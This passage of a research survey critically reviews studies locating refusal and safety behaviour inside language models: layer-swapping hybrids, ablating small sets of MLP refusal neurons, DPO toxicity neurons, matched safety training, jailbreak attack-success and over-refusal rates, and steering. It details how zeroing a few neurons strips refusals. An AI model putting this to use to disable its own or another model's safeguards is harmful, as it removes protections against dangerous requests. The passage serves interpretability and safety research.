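Laubrock also tested the effect of the training data by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without 1,994 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news texts. The added examples raised d′ on the textbook summaries from −0.12 to 1.39. They lowered it on the chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because features that distinguish AI from human news can indicate the opposite in chats. A small part of the training data can therefore determine whether fine-tuning improves or worsens a model's judgments.

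Written reasoning seems to transfer between checkpoints more easily than internal states do. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct wrote out their reasoning on addition problems, and each then tried to finish the problems from the others' text. All three got more answers right with the final checkpoint's reasoning, and they did about equally well when given the same text. Unlike the late layers in Zhou's test, they did not need input from the same checkpoint.

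### The claim that preference training sits in one layer

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), an earlier study of a single small model, found a much simpler pattern. It compared Llama 3.2 1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of replies, using pairs in which people had preferred one reply. Chaudhury replaced the base model's internal states at one layer with those of the tuned model and measured how much this favored the preferred reply. The middle layers had the largest effect, and the early and late layers had little. Chaudhury concludes that preference training works through a narrow group of middle layers, with layer 8 of 16 as the bottleneck.

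Replacing the state at one layer does not isolate that layer's effect, because the tuned model's state at layer 8, for example, also depends on all the layers before it. If the replacement covers every position in the text, the result is one of Zhou's hybrids, with tuned early layers and base late layers.

This makes the weak effect of the last layers puzzling. Inserting the tuned model's final state should give the base model nearly the same predictions as the tuned model. If inserting it has little effect, the two complete models must score these replies about equally, and the peak in the middle is a property of the hybrid, not of either model.

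The statistical evidence for layer 8 is also weak. Chaudhury used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so larger differences at that layer were associated with smaller gains. Neighboring layers usually have similar states, and LASSO tends to keep only one of several similar predictors.

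Chaudhury also reports that four directions in the internal states at layer 9 reproduce nearly the full effect. The paper gives the share of variation in those directions as about 15% in the text but 98.6% in a table. If the table is right, the four directions contain almost everything in the original states, so their similar effect is unsurprising.

The comparison also does not isolate preference training, because the difference between the two releases includes every stage of Meta's post-training. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it "DPO" in a figure. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one pair of models and a small sample. The study is a reason to test middle layers in larger models, but it does not show that alignment is confined to middle layers.

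### Effects that only hybrids have

A hybrid can score outside the range of its two parent models. When Laubrock replaced only the first layer of the Apertus base model with the fine-tuned checkpoint's first layer, d′ for authorship rose to 0.73, above both the base model's 0.43 and the fine-tuned model's −0.04. On this task, 10 of 36 hybrids of Apertus and OLMo 2 fell reliably outside their parents' range, compared with 1 of 28 on a control task that fine-tuning had barely affected. Laubrock notes that the control task was easier, so the out-of-range scores may come from judgments that are close to chance.

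Hidden pathways are one possible cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term for parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output when a researcher changes the internal state. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in language models to see when interventions would use them. On one task, 81–100% of an optimized intervention's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. Zhou and Laubrock exchange whole states instead of searching for the change that works best, which should reduce this risk but not remove it.

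A hybrid that works well also doesn't prove that the two original models compute the same thing. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that the usual test checks only whether the later layers can use the state they receive. The early layers of the two models may still treat some inputs differently.

Failed exchanges are also hard to interpret. Dalton could tell from Olmo 3's internal states whether a column of an addition problem received a carried 1. But in 64 test pairs, replacing those states with states from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer. The model may store the carry in several places, or Dalton may have replaced the wrong states.

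Zhou's prompts also differ from ordinary use in that they leave out the chat template, so that both models receive the same tokens. In *The Convergence Gap*, omitting the template reduced the difference between instruction-tuned and base models from 1.18 to 0.55 nats. When Zhou instead used text that each model had produced in its normal format, upstream dependence was still about 1.5 logits, so the missing template does not explain the effect.

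The four-cell test scores individual tokens, which is its largest gap for a study of refusal. A single token can matter, since forcing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to use the base model's token where the two models began to disagree lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 74.9% to 71.7%. But Zhou did not have the hybrids write complete replies, and only 75 of the 600 prompts were harmful requests, which were averaged with the rest. A direct test would give harmful requests to all four combinations and count the refusals. If the hybrid with the base model's early layers and the post-trained late layers refused as often as the full post-trained model, refusal would resemble OpenMath2's mathematics, and protecting the late layers might be enough. If the hybrid refused much less often, a defender would have to protect the early layers too.

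## Refusal neurons in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Zhou's hybrids swap large parts of a network at once, but refusal may depend on a few neurons within those parts. In *Perturbation Probing* (April 2026), Liu and colleagues rank individual MLP neurons by their contribution to refusal, then remove the contribution of the top 50. The model's preference for refusing falls by about 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but doesn't change in Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in a few MLP neurons in Qwen, spread along the residual stream in Llama, and shielded by normalization in Gemma. Their data fit this division poorly, because models within a family often differ more than the families do.

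### The refusal logit gap

A chat model usually shows with its first token whether it will refuse. Refusals tend to start with "I" or "Sorry", and compliant replies with "Sure" or "Here". The refusal logit gap compares the scores of the two groups at that position:

F = (mean logit of refusal tokens) − (mean logit of compliance tokens)

F is the average for the refusal tokens minus the average for the compliance tokens, so averages of 18 and 12 give an F of 6. A positive F predicts that the model will refuse. The sign of F matched the reply on 94–100% of harmful prompts in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

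A neuron's direct effect on F is its activation a multiplied by its coupling c, which measures how strongly its output vector favors refusal tokens over compliance tokens. To find the neurons that respond to harmfulness, Liu and colleagues run each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once in a slightly altered form that the model recognizes less readily as harmful. If Δa is the resulting change in activation, the neuron's signed importance is

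I = c × Δa

For example, a neuron with a coupling of 0.5 whose activation drops from 4 to 1 has an importance of −1.5, so it accounts for 1.5 units of the fall in the gap.

This score counts only the direct path from a neuron to the output. An early neuron that works by changing the input to later attention heads gets a low score, even if refusal depends on it. This may be one reason the top neurons in Qwen3-4B all lie in about the last fifth of the network, even though transplanting the weights of layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals. The two results are compatible if earlier layers detect a harmful request and late neurons turn that signal into "I'm sorry".

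### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Qwen3-4B has 350,208 MLP neurons, so the top 50 are 0.014% of the total. Setting their activations to zero cut the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 other prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Setting the top 50 neurons to their activations from harmful prompts made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested.

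These neurons clearly affect refusal as a group, but their ranking within the group is less certain. The top 10 cut the gap by 56% in one comparison and by 1.8% on HarmBench. When the same method is applied to requests about suicide, about two thirds of the neurons it selects are also in the set for harmful requests in general, but the neuron ranked first in the general set is not among the top 500 for suicide.

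The size of the effect also depends on how the gap is calculated. Another test on the same 16 prompts used the highest logit in each group of tokens instead of the mean, and the drop was 49%.

### Refusal or only its wording

Liu and colleagues argue that the 50 neurons control how Qwen3-4B words a refusal, not whether it refuses. Of its replies to 520 AdvBench requests, 296 changed from a stock refusal to a warning that the act is illegal or dangerous, and 96 became hedged or unclear. They classified only three as compliant, and all three contained disclaimers.

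However, the paper also reports that 12 of the 14 refusals among the original 16 prompts flipped to compliance. This would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were near 3 in 520.

The two tests probably define compliance differently. The AdvBench test has a separate category for warnings, while the smaller test has only refusals and compliance. If the smaller test counts every reply without a stock refusal as compliant, the matching AdvBench figure is 395 of 520 (76%), reasonably close to 12 of 14. The smaller test also stopped each reply after 60 tokens. Some of the unclear AdvBench replies began as an article or a story before changing course, and these could look compliant if cut short.

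Liu and colleagues do not reconcile the two results, so this explanation is a guess. If the 12 replies did contain usable instructions, the neurons would control more than wording. A classifier that scores the content of whole replies could determine whether they did.

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) set 0.1% of MLP neurons, about seven times the share in Qwen3-4B, to zero in eight instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models. Refusals of 100 harmful requests, as judged by keywords, fell by more than half in six of the models. But a language model's ratings of the replies for harmfulness, deception and dangerousness rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models.

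Llama therefore did not give harmful answers to many of the prompts it stopped refusing, which supports the idea that the neurons mostly control wording. The larger rise in harmful answers from Qwen suggests that disabling more neurons can also affect the substance of a reply.

The refusal rates in this study are approximate. The unmodified Llama 3.2 1B refuses 43% of requests in one table and 90% in another. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts they used to select neurons, but those prompts can't affect the unmodified model, because none of its neurons have been turned off.

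### Differences between and within families

Liu and colleagues also tried three gradient methods, which rank neurons by how strongly the gap responds to small changes in their activations. The table compares the effect of disabling 50 neurons chosen by each approach. It also includes the drop in refusals that Herring and colleagues found with their larger sets, and the FFN/Skip ratio, which measures the last MLP's contribution to refusal.

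| Model | FFN/Skip ratio | Gap drop, signed importance | Gap drop, best gradient method | Drop in refusals, Herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.57 | 61% | 52% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.06 | 57% | 63% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.23 | 58% | 64% | – |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.34 | 29% | 32% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 34% | 49% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 30% | 43% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.20 | 39% | – | – |
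| Gemma 2 9B | – | 0% | – | – |
| Gemma 4 | – | 0% | – | – |

Llama 3.2 3B's drop is 34% in this experiment, 39% in the family comparison and 47% in a third experiment, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

Much of the contrast between Qwen and Llama comes from the method of choosing neurons. With signed importance, the drop is 27 points larger in Qwen3 4B than in Llama 3.2 3B. With the best method for each model, the difference is 12 points. Signed importance apparently misses some of the neurons that matter in Llama, which makes refusal there look more spread out than it is.

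Models within a family also vary a great deal. Qwen3.5 2B showed a smaller drop than either Llama model under the best method for each. In Herring and colleagues' experiment, refusals fell by 36–98% in the four Qwen2.5 models (78% on average) and by 44–79% in the four Llama models (62% on average). The families may therefore differ somewhat, but the smallest drop in that experiment was in Qwen2.5 3B.

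A fixed cutoff of 50 neurons adds to the problem because it covers most of the effect in Qwen3-4B but only part of it in Qwen2.5 7B. The effect begins to level off at about 37 neurons in Qwen3-4B and at an estimated 284 in Qwen2.5 7B.

### Testing the FFN/Skip ratio

Liu and colleagues propose the FFN/Skip ratio as a way to predict how much a model's refusals depend on a few neurons, without disabling any:

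FFN/Skip = |d · m| / |d · h|

Here h is the residual stream entering the last layer, m is the output of that layer's MLP, and d is the direction that makes refusal tokens more likely relative to compliance tokens. If the residual stream already favors refusal by 10 units and the last MLP adds 5, the ratio is 0.5. A high ratio suggests that the last layer still has a large effect on whether the model refuses, and a low one suggests that earlier layers have mostly determined this.

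Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in the effect of disabling neurons (R² = 0.81). Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, where Liu and colleagues work, suggests using the ratio as a "safety fragility score" to compare models without attacking them.

The correlation is much weaker among the six Qwen and Llama models in the table, where the ratio and the drop from signed importance have an R² of only 0.11. Adding Gemma 3 4B, and assuming a ratio of zero for Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, raises R² to about 0.5. The full set contains other models, so this doesn't disprove the reported correlation, but much of that correlation may come from the difference between models with some effect and models with none.

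The ratio fails most clearly for the two Qwen2.5 models. It is 1.06 for the 7B version and 0.23 for the 14B version, but disabling 50 neurons cut the gap by 57% in one and 58% in the other. Anyone relying on the ratio would wrongly conclude that the 7B model was far more fragile.

The two Qwen2.5 models also undermine the claim that the training recipe matters more than size, because they belong to the same generation and their ratios differ more than fourfold. Liu and colleagues base the claim on five Qwen models from three generations. The two Qwen3.5 models support it, with ratios of 0.34 at 2B and 0.32 at 4B. Size may matter after all, or Alibaba may have trained the two Qwen2.5 models differently, but five models are too few to tell.

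The ratio may also be unstable, because its denominator is close to zero when earlier layers push about equally toward refusal and compliance. The ratio can then be very large even when the last MLP does nothing unusual. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives a safety ratio of 0.36 in one place and 0.22 in another.

It isn't clear which version of the ratio produced the R² of 0.81. Liu and colleagues write that a version based only on the MLP reached 0.52 and that the better version also captures signals carried by attention, but the formula they print contains only the MLP's output.

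### Normalization in three generations of Gemma

In Llama and Qwen, an MLP neuron adds its output directly to the residual stream. Gemma first normalizes the MLP's combined output by its root mean square, so a neuron's coupling in Gemma also depends on the other neurons, and calculating it from the weights alone gives wrong rankings. Liu and colleagues correct for this by perturbing each activation slightly and measuring how the gap changes.

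Output normalization can also hide part of the effect of disabling neurons. Suppose an MLP's output has two entries, 4 for refusal and 3 for everything else, and disabling some neurons cuts the refusal entry to 2. Without output normalization, as in Llama or Qwen, the refusal entry falls by 50%. With output normalization and equal gains, it falls by 31%, from 4/3.54 = 1.13 to 2/2.55 = 0.78. Normalization hides the whole effect only if every entry shrinks in the same proportion, which is unlikely when the disabled neurons specialize in refusal.

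Gemma 3 is a problem for this explanation because it has the same arrangement as Gemma 2. Liu and colleagues write that Gemma 3 "uses a different architecture that permits ablation", but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes normalization both before and after each block. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) confirms this for the 4B version, the size Liu and colleagues tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same placement. All three generations normalize the MLP's output, but disabling the top 50 neurons had an effect only in Gemma 3.

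Other design changes don't explain the pattern either. Gemma 3 introduced normalization of the queries and keys in attention, but Gemma 4 has it too. Gemma 2 caps its final logits by replacing each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), but Gemma 3 does not. The cap turns logits of 40 and 30 into 26.1 and 22.8, which shrinks the gap between them from 10 to about 3.3.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that this cap accounts for most of the difference between Gemma 2 and other models in how well a linear approximation predicts the effect of an intervention. The cap could similarly distort the refusal gap, but it would shrink a real effect without reducing it to zero.

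The strongest evidence against the normalization explanation comes from another behavior in Gemma 2 9B, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user's false statement. Liu and colleagues found that disabling 200 neurons that affect sycophancy cut the corresponding logit gap by 58%. Those neurons' outputs pass through the same kind of normalization, so it can't block all effects of disabling MLP neurons.

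Gemma 2 also has an internal refusal signal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers to separate requests that a model should refuse on safety grounds from similarly worded harmless ones. Accuracy was 86% in Gemma 2 9B and 82% in both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. However, removing 50 neurons from Gemma 2 does not weaken the signal's effect on the first token.

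Liu and colleagues suggest a second mechanism, in which earlier MLPs in Gemma 2 push toward refusal but attention cancels their contribution before it reaches the output. To distinguish this from shielding by normalization, researchers could disable the neurons but keep dividing the MLP's output by its original root mean square. If the refusal gap then fell, it would mean normalization had been hiding the neurons' effect. If the gap stayed the same, either attention was cancelling the effect or the method had picked the wrong neurons.

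The three Gemma models also differ in training, and the two whose sizes are known differ in size. Gemma 4 may be unusual for unrelated reasons. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) reports an anomaly in Gemma 4's internal states that does not occur in the first three generations and does not correspond to where normalization is placed. One result per generation is not enough to determine what protects refusal in Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, and describing this protection as a trait of Gemma models in general is too broad.

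### Why Qwen's refusal neurons may not be changed weights

None of the top 50 refusal neurons in Qwen2.5 7B had weights that changed by more than the minimum that Liu and colleagues count as salient. An unchanged neuron can still gain a new role if a changed attention head sends it a stronger harmfulness signal, as with the "Sorry" neuron in the toy network.

The base model already has a gap of about +4 on harmful requests, and post-training raises it to about +16. On this account, the neurons formed during pretraining, and post-training mostly changed how strongly earlier layers drive them.

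Herring and colleagues found some support for this in base models, where the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts also lie in the last layers. Setting them to zero mostly changed the topic or phrasing of a reply. The researchers conclude that these neurons control refusal only after post-training. But most of the base models rarely refused anything, so there was little refusal to remove.

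The exception is the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, which refused 35% of the requests before the intervention and 21% after it. That is a relative drop of 40%, slightly more than in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B. This base model may therefore already have had working refusal neurons, possibly because its pretraining data contained refusals.

Liu and colleagues' evidence that the neurons' weights stayed the same is weaker. Every MLP matrix in Qwen2.5 7B changed at least slightly, and many small changes below the floor could add up. Fifty neurons are only part of the relevant group in this model. In the Qwen-based transplants, copying MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying attention weights, so at least one round of safety training on a Qwen model stored much of its effect in MLPs.

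Two swaps in Qwen2.5 7B would test the account directly. Copying the 50 neurons' weights from the instruction-tuned model into the base model should leave the gap near +4, while copying their activations should move it much of the way to +16.

### Toxic neurons after DPO

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran a similar test on four base models that they trained with DPO to avoid toxic text. They used 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit such text. Earlier work on GPT-2 had attributed most of DPO's effect to lower activations in a few neurons that promote toxic words.

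To check this, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize toxic comments from each model's internal states. They selected the 256 neurons whose output vectors pointed most strongly in the classifier's toxic direction. In the base model, they then set these neurons' activations to their post-DPO averages and changed nothing else. A separate classifier scored the toxicity of the resulting replies.

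The 256 neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Slightly more than half of all MLP neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO, and changing all of them came much closer to reproducing the full effect.

| Model | Share of DPO's effect from 256 toxic neurons | Neurons in the larger set | Share of DPO's effect from the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 239,460 | 85% |
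| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 123,898 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 238,236 | 117% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 57,501 | 121% |

The larger set can exceed 100% because it leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted toward toxicity. It contains four groups, since a neuron's output vector can point toward or away from toxicity and its activation can be positive or negative. DPO reduced toxicity by lowering the activation of neurons that point toward it and raising the activation of those that point away. In Llama, the four groups contributed about equally to the reduction. In the other models, most of it came from neurons that point toward toxicity and have positive activations, and from neurons that point away and have negative activations.

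The share for the 256 neurons is highest in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Among the three newer models, the share in Mistral is more than five times that in Llama, although their MLPs have the same dimensions. The average change in activation was also much larger in Mistral (16.7%) than in Llama (0.7%). Yang and colleagues trained all the models on the same kind of data but set the penalty for drifting from the base model separately for each, so the difference may not come from the families themselves.

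DPO barely changed the neurons' output vectors, which had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that post-training can work mainly by changing how active existing neurons are. But in Yang and colleagues' models, the effect came from small shifts in hundreds of thousands of neurons rather than 50.

These results don't contradict each other, because a neuron can be essential to a behavior and still account for very little of what training changed. Suppose a neuron contributed 10 units to refusal before post-training and 11 after it. Setting the neuron to zero, as Liu and colleagues do, removes all 11 units. Giving the neuron its post-training activation in the base model, as Yang and colleagues do, adds only 1.

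The studies also measure different behaviors. Liu and colleagues measure the choice of one token, which a few neurons in late layers can change, while Yang and colleagues measure toxicity over 20 generated tokens.

The training method can also limit where a change appears. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports a sparse set of safety neurons that was consistent across repeated trials. But its models were trained for safety with (IA)³, a light form of fine-tuning that only rescales activations, and the study does not show whether full fine-tuning produces the same neurons.

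## The same safety training applied to Llama, Gemma and Qwen

Comparisons of released models can't separate the effects of model family from those of post-training, because each developer post-trains differently. In an experiment published in September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B the same three kinds of safety training. They then compared how the nine resulting models refuse requests.

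### One recipe for three base models

The first method is ordinary SFT. The second, reasoning SFT, precedes the answer with an explanation of whether the request is safe. The third is the preference method ORPO.

Both kinds of SFT use 16,000 harmless prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests. Hu, Datla and colleagues prepared this data for *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), with GPT-4o writing the reasoning. The training settings are the same for Llama and Gemma. The paper describes the Qwen runs as matched too, but doesn't list their settings. The model page, Featherless' *qwen3-8b-safety-ra-sft* (2026), confirms that training started from the base version of Qwen3 8B, although the paper calls Qwen3 8B a reasoning model, which could mean Alibaba's post-trained release.

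Among models trained with the same method, a difference between families can come from anything that differs between the base models, including how often they refuse before any safety training, but not from the developers' own post-training.

The training is less well matched between methods. The SFT data lacks the rejected replies that ORPO needs, so ORPO uses a different set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, apparently without any of the harmless Alpaca prompts. Both methods use the same batch size and number of passes through the data. ORPO makes about 260 updates and SFT about 470, but ORPO trains on nearly three times as many safety prompts.

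The choice of pairs can matter a lot in preference training. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 1,000 selected pairs made a small Qwen model slightly safer than DPO on 5,000 unselected ones, and Llama 3.1 8B also did better with a smaller, filtered set. Any advantage of ORPO over SFT may therefore come from its data.

### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

Nguyen and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT prompts took seven forms, such as role-play or text with the vowels removed, with 60 prompts in each. The researchers also measured over-refusal on 250 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones.

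| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
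| Qwen3 8B | none | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO has the lowest attack success on both sets in all three families. ORPO's effect is largest in Gemma, where attack success on WildJailbreak falls by 56 points, compared with 34 in Llama and 32 in Qwen. These results contradict a summary table in the paper, which lists reasoning SFT as having the strongest reduction.

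If we exclude ORPO, which used different data, the base model matters more than the method on WildJailbreak. SFT and reasoning SFT differ by only 2 points on average, while the family averages range from 36% for Qwen to 47% for Llama. The method matters more on StrongREJECT, where reasoning cuts average attack success from 24% to 6%.

Over-refusal depends on both the model and the training method. SFT makes all three models refuse many harmless prompts, even though four fifths of its training prompts are harmless. Reasoning almost eliminates over-refusal in Gemma, but Llama still refuses 43% of harmless prompts. This could be because Llama often skips the written reasoning and answers directly, whereas Gemma and Qwen consistently write it out. Counting Llama's over-refusals separately for replies with and without written reasoning would test this.

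Each of the nine models comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated restricted versions of safety training with four random seeds, and attack success had a standard deviation of 2 to 7 points. This variation is enough to account for the difference between SFT and reasoning SFT on WildJailbreak in Llama.

Yu and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct the same training with SFT and with DPO. DPO raised over-refusal on XSTest from 1% to 3% in Llama and from 5% to 35% in Qwen, whereas the two families had almost the same rate after ORPO. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), by contrast, DPO after SFT increased refusals of harmless requests from 22% to 31% in Llama and reduced them from 19% to 14% in a 7B Qwen model. The same training clearly affects base models differently,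 but no family is consistently more prone to over-refusal.

### The refusal direction after reasoning training

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and compared the directions across training methods. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction.

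This result is stronger because ORPO uses a different dataset. SFT and reasoning SFT share the same prompts, so they should be the closest pair if prompts determined the direction.

Training with reasoning also changes how the direction's length, relative to the average length of the internal states, varies across layers. After SFT and ORPO, this relative length peaks around layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen. After reasoning SFT, it rises gradually through both networks without a sharp peak. Gemma differs mainly after ORPO, where the direction becomes longest in the late layers.

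The direction may be separate because it was measured at the end of the prompt. At that point, an SFT model is about to write the first word of a refusal or an answer. A model trained on reasoning begins with reasoning, whether it goes on to refuse or answer, so its internal states need not contain the decision yet. Llama is evidence against this explanation, because it often refuses direct harmful requests without writing any reasoning, and its direction still differs. Measuring again at the end of the reasoning would show whether the three methods' directions converge once the model has to decide.

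### Attention heads and MLPs

To find the components that affect refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one internal state with its counterpart from a harmless prompt, and measured

Δ = [F(patched) − F(harmful)] / [F(harmless) − F(harmful)]

Here F is the refusal logit gap, which is the logit of the most probable refusal token minus that of the most probable compliance token. If F is 8 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one, and replacing an MLP's output lowers it from 8 to 3, that MLP has an effect of 0.5. A negative effect means that the component made refusal less likely.

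They first patched whole layers, then tested the MLPs and the most promising attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects. The table gives the component with the largest effect in each model. The number in brackets is the average rank correlation between the original ranking of components and rankings from resampled prompts. A value of 1 means the order never changes.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
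|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | head 25, layer 30 (0.75) | MLP, layer 31 (0.81) | MLP, layer 29 (0.63) |
| Gemma 2 9B | MLP, layer 40 (0.45) | MLP, layer 39 (0.93) | MLP, layer 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP, layer 32 (0.79) | MLP, layer 31 (0.90) | MLP, layer 32 (0.87) |

In Llama, influence shifts from attention to MLPs as the training method changes. Head 25's effect shrinks from −0.33 after SFT to −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. The last layer's MLP has the largest effect after reasoning SFT, at 0.90, while ORPO spreads the effect over several MLPs.

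Head 25 opposes refusal, so this isn't a case of one head storing refusal. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attacks may succeed less often because the head weakens. But Llama over-refuses most after SFT, when the head opposes refusal most strongly, so other components must outweigh it then.

Qwen relies on late MLPs under all three methods. After ORPO, its strongest MLP has an effect of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for its strongest head. The sign of the effect can change with the method. After reasoning SFT, the layer 31 MLP has an effect of −0.36, meaning it works against refusal.

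In Gemma, all the tested components have similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47, after SFT and ORPO. With reasoning SFT, the heads have almost no effect, while one late MLP has an effect of −0.44 and another 0.25.

We would expect unstable rankings in Gemma if many components have nearly equal effects, because small changes in the prompts would then reorder them. The instability doesn't cast doubt on the effects themselves. However, resampling prompts tests only one source of error. A second training run might produce different leading components, and even the same Gemma model switched from refusal to compliance on 18 of 256 harmless prompts when the researchers ran it a second time.

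Gemma's uniform effects are harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as redundant, but replacing one component should change little if others can take its place. The effects of five MLPs and five heads would add up to at least 2.4 times the whole difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt. Strong interactions between components could produce such a total, as could a bug in the code that replaces the states.

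The code may be faulty. The steering experiments, like patching, modify internal states, and a steering strength of 0 should leave the model unchanged. Yet at strength 0, Qwen after ORPO scores 49.5% on MMLU questions with the code attached to one set of layers and 57.0% with it attached to another. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge such differences. Replacing each component's output with an exact copy of itself, which should have no effect, would show whether patching has the same problem. Yu and colleagues ran a similar check on their own code, and the output stayed exactly the same.

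### What the search leaves out

The comparison favors MLPs because it sets a whole MLP against a single attention head, and Llama and Qwen have 32 heads per layer. Ten heads with small effects could together matter as much as one MLP, so the results don't show that attention as a whole is unimportant in Qwen.

The search also leaves out early and middle layers, because it keeps the five layers with the largest effects, and those will be late layers in any model. The state at a later layer already contains more of the computation, and replacing the last state where the reply begins would necessarily give the harmless prompt's output. Nguyen and colleagues did this deliberately, since they wanted to study where a model carries out a refusal. But the search could not have found anything in layers 8 to 11, whose MLP weights transferred the most refusal in the transplants.

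*How Alignment Routes* suggests that such a search might miss attention heads whose direct effects are small but necessary. It describes attention heads in intermediate layers that detect sensitive content and trigger later heads, which strengthen the signal toward refusal. The pattern appears in twelve models from six developers. The first head in the chain contributes less than 1% of the direct effect on the output but is still necessary. Qwen's late MLPs could depend on such a head and still rank above every head in the patching results.

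The finding that late MLPs lead in Qwen also fits the neuron studies of released Qwen models, but those studies found Llama's influential neurons in MLPs too.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou conclude in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, from eleven released models, that the post-training recipe, not the architecture, determines whether refusal is concentrated or distributed. The matched experiment supports the claim that the recipe matters, since changing the method changes the leading components in Llama and the spread of effects in Gemma. But SFT with the same data gives a dominant head in Llama, a dominant MLP in Qwen and nearly equal effects in Gemma, so the base model matters too.

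### Is distillation the reason Gemma differs?

In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions under the three methods become more alike in layers 13 to 21, and ORPO sharply lengthens the direction in late layers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma was trained by distillation, though that explanation is untested. But Gemma also differs from Llama and Qwen in depth, output normalization and pretraining data.

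There is better evidence that pretraining data can have this kind of effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model. One was trained on ordinary web text at the end of pretraining and the other on safety-related text, but their supervised tuning matched. DPO on general preferences then reduced refusal by 9.1 points in the first and 6.8 in the second. So two base models can respond differently to the same post-training even when they don't differ in architecture or distillation.

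All such explanations are hard to test with only one model size per family. A comparison with the undistilled Gemma 2 27B would also need a larger Llama or Qwen to show the effect of size alone. The results describe three base models, and other models in the same families may behave differently.

### Steering toward refusal

Steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without changing its weights. Nguyen and colleagues add a multiple α of a refusal vector v to the residual stream:

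h′ = h + αv

In Llama, even small values of α damage general accuracy. On 200 MMLU questions, accuracy after SFT falls from 35.5% to 16.5% at α = 5 and to 0% at α = 10. Accuracy also falls from 28.5% to 0% after ORPO and from 31.5% to 4% after reasoning SFT.

The comparison for Gemma and Qwen uses two sets of five layers. The "recognition" layers are where the refusal direction is longest relative to the internal states, and the "execution" layers are where patching has the largest effect. The table shows the results as α rises from 0 to 20.

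| Model and training | Layers steered | WildJailbreak attack success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT | execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
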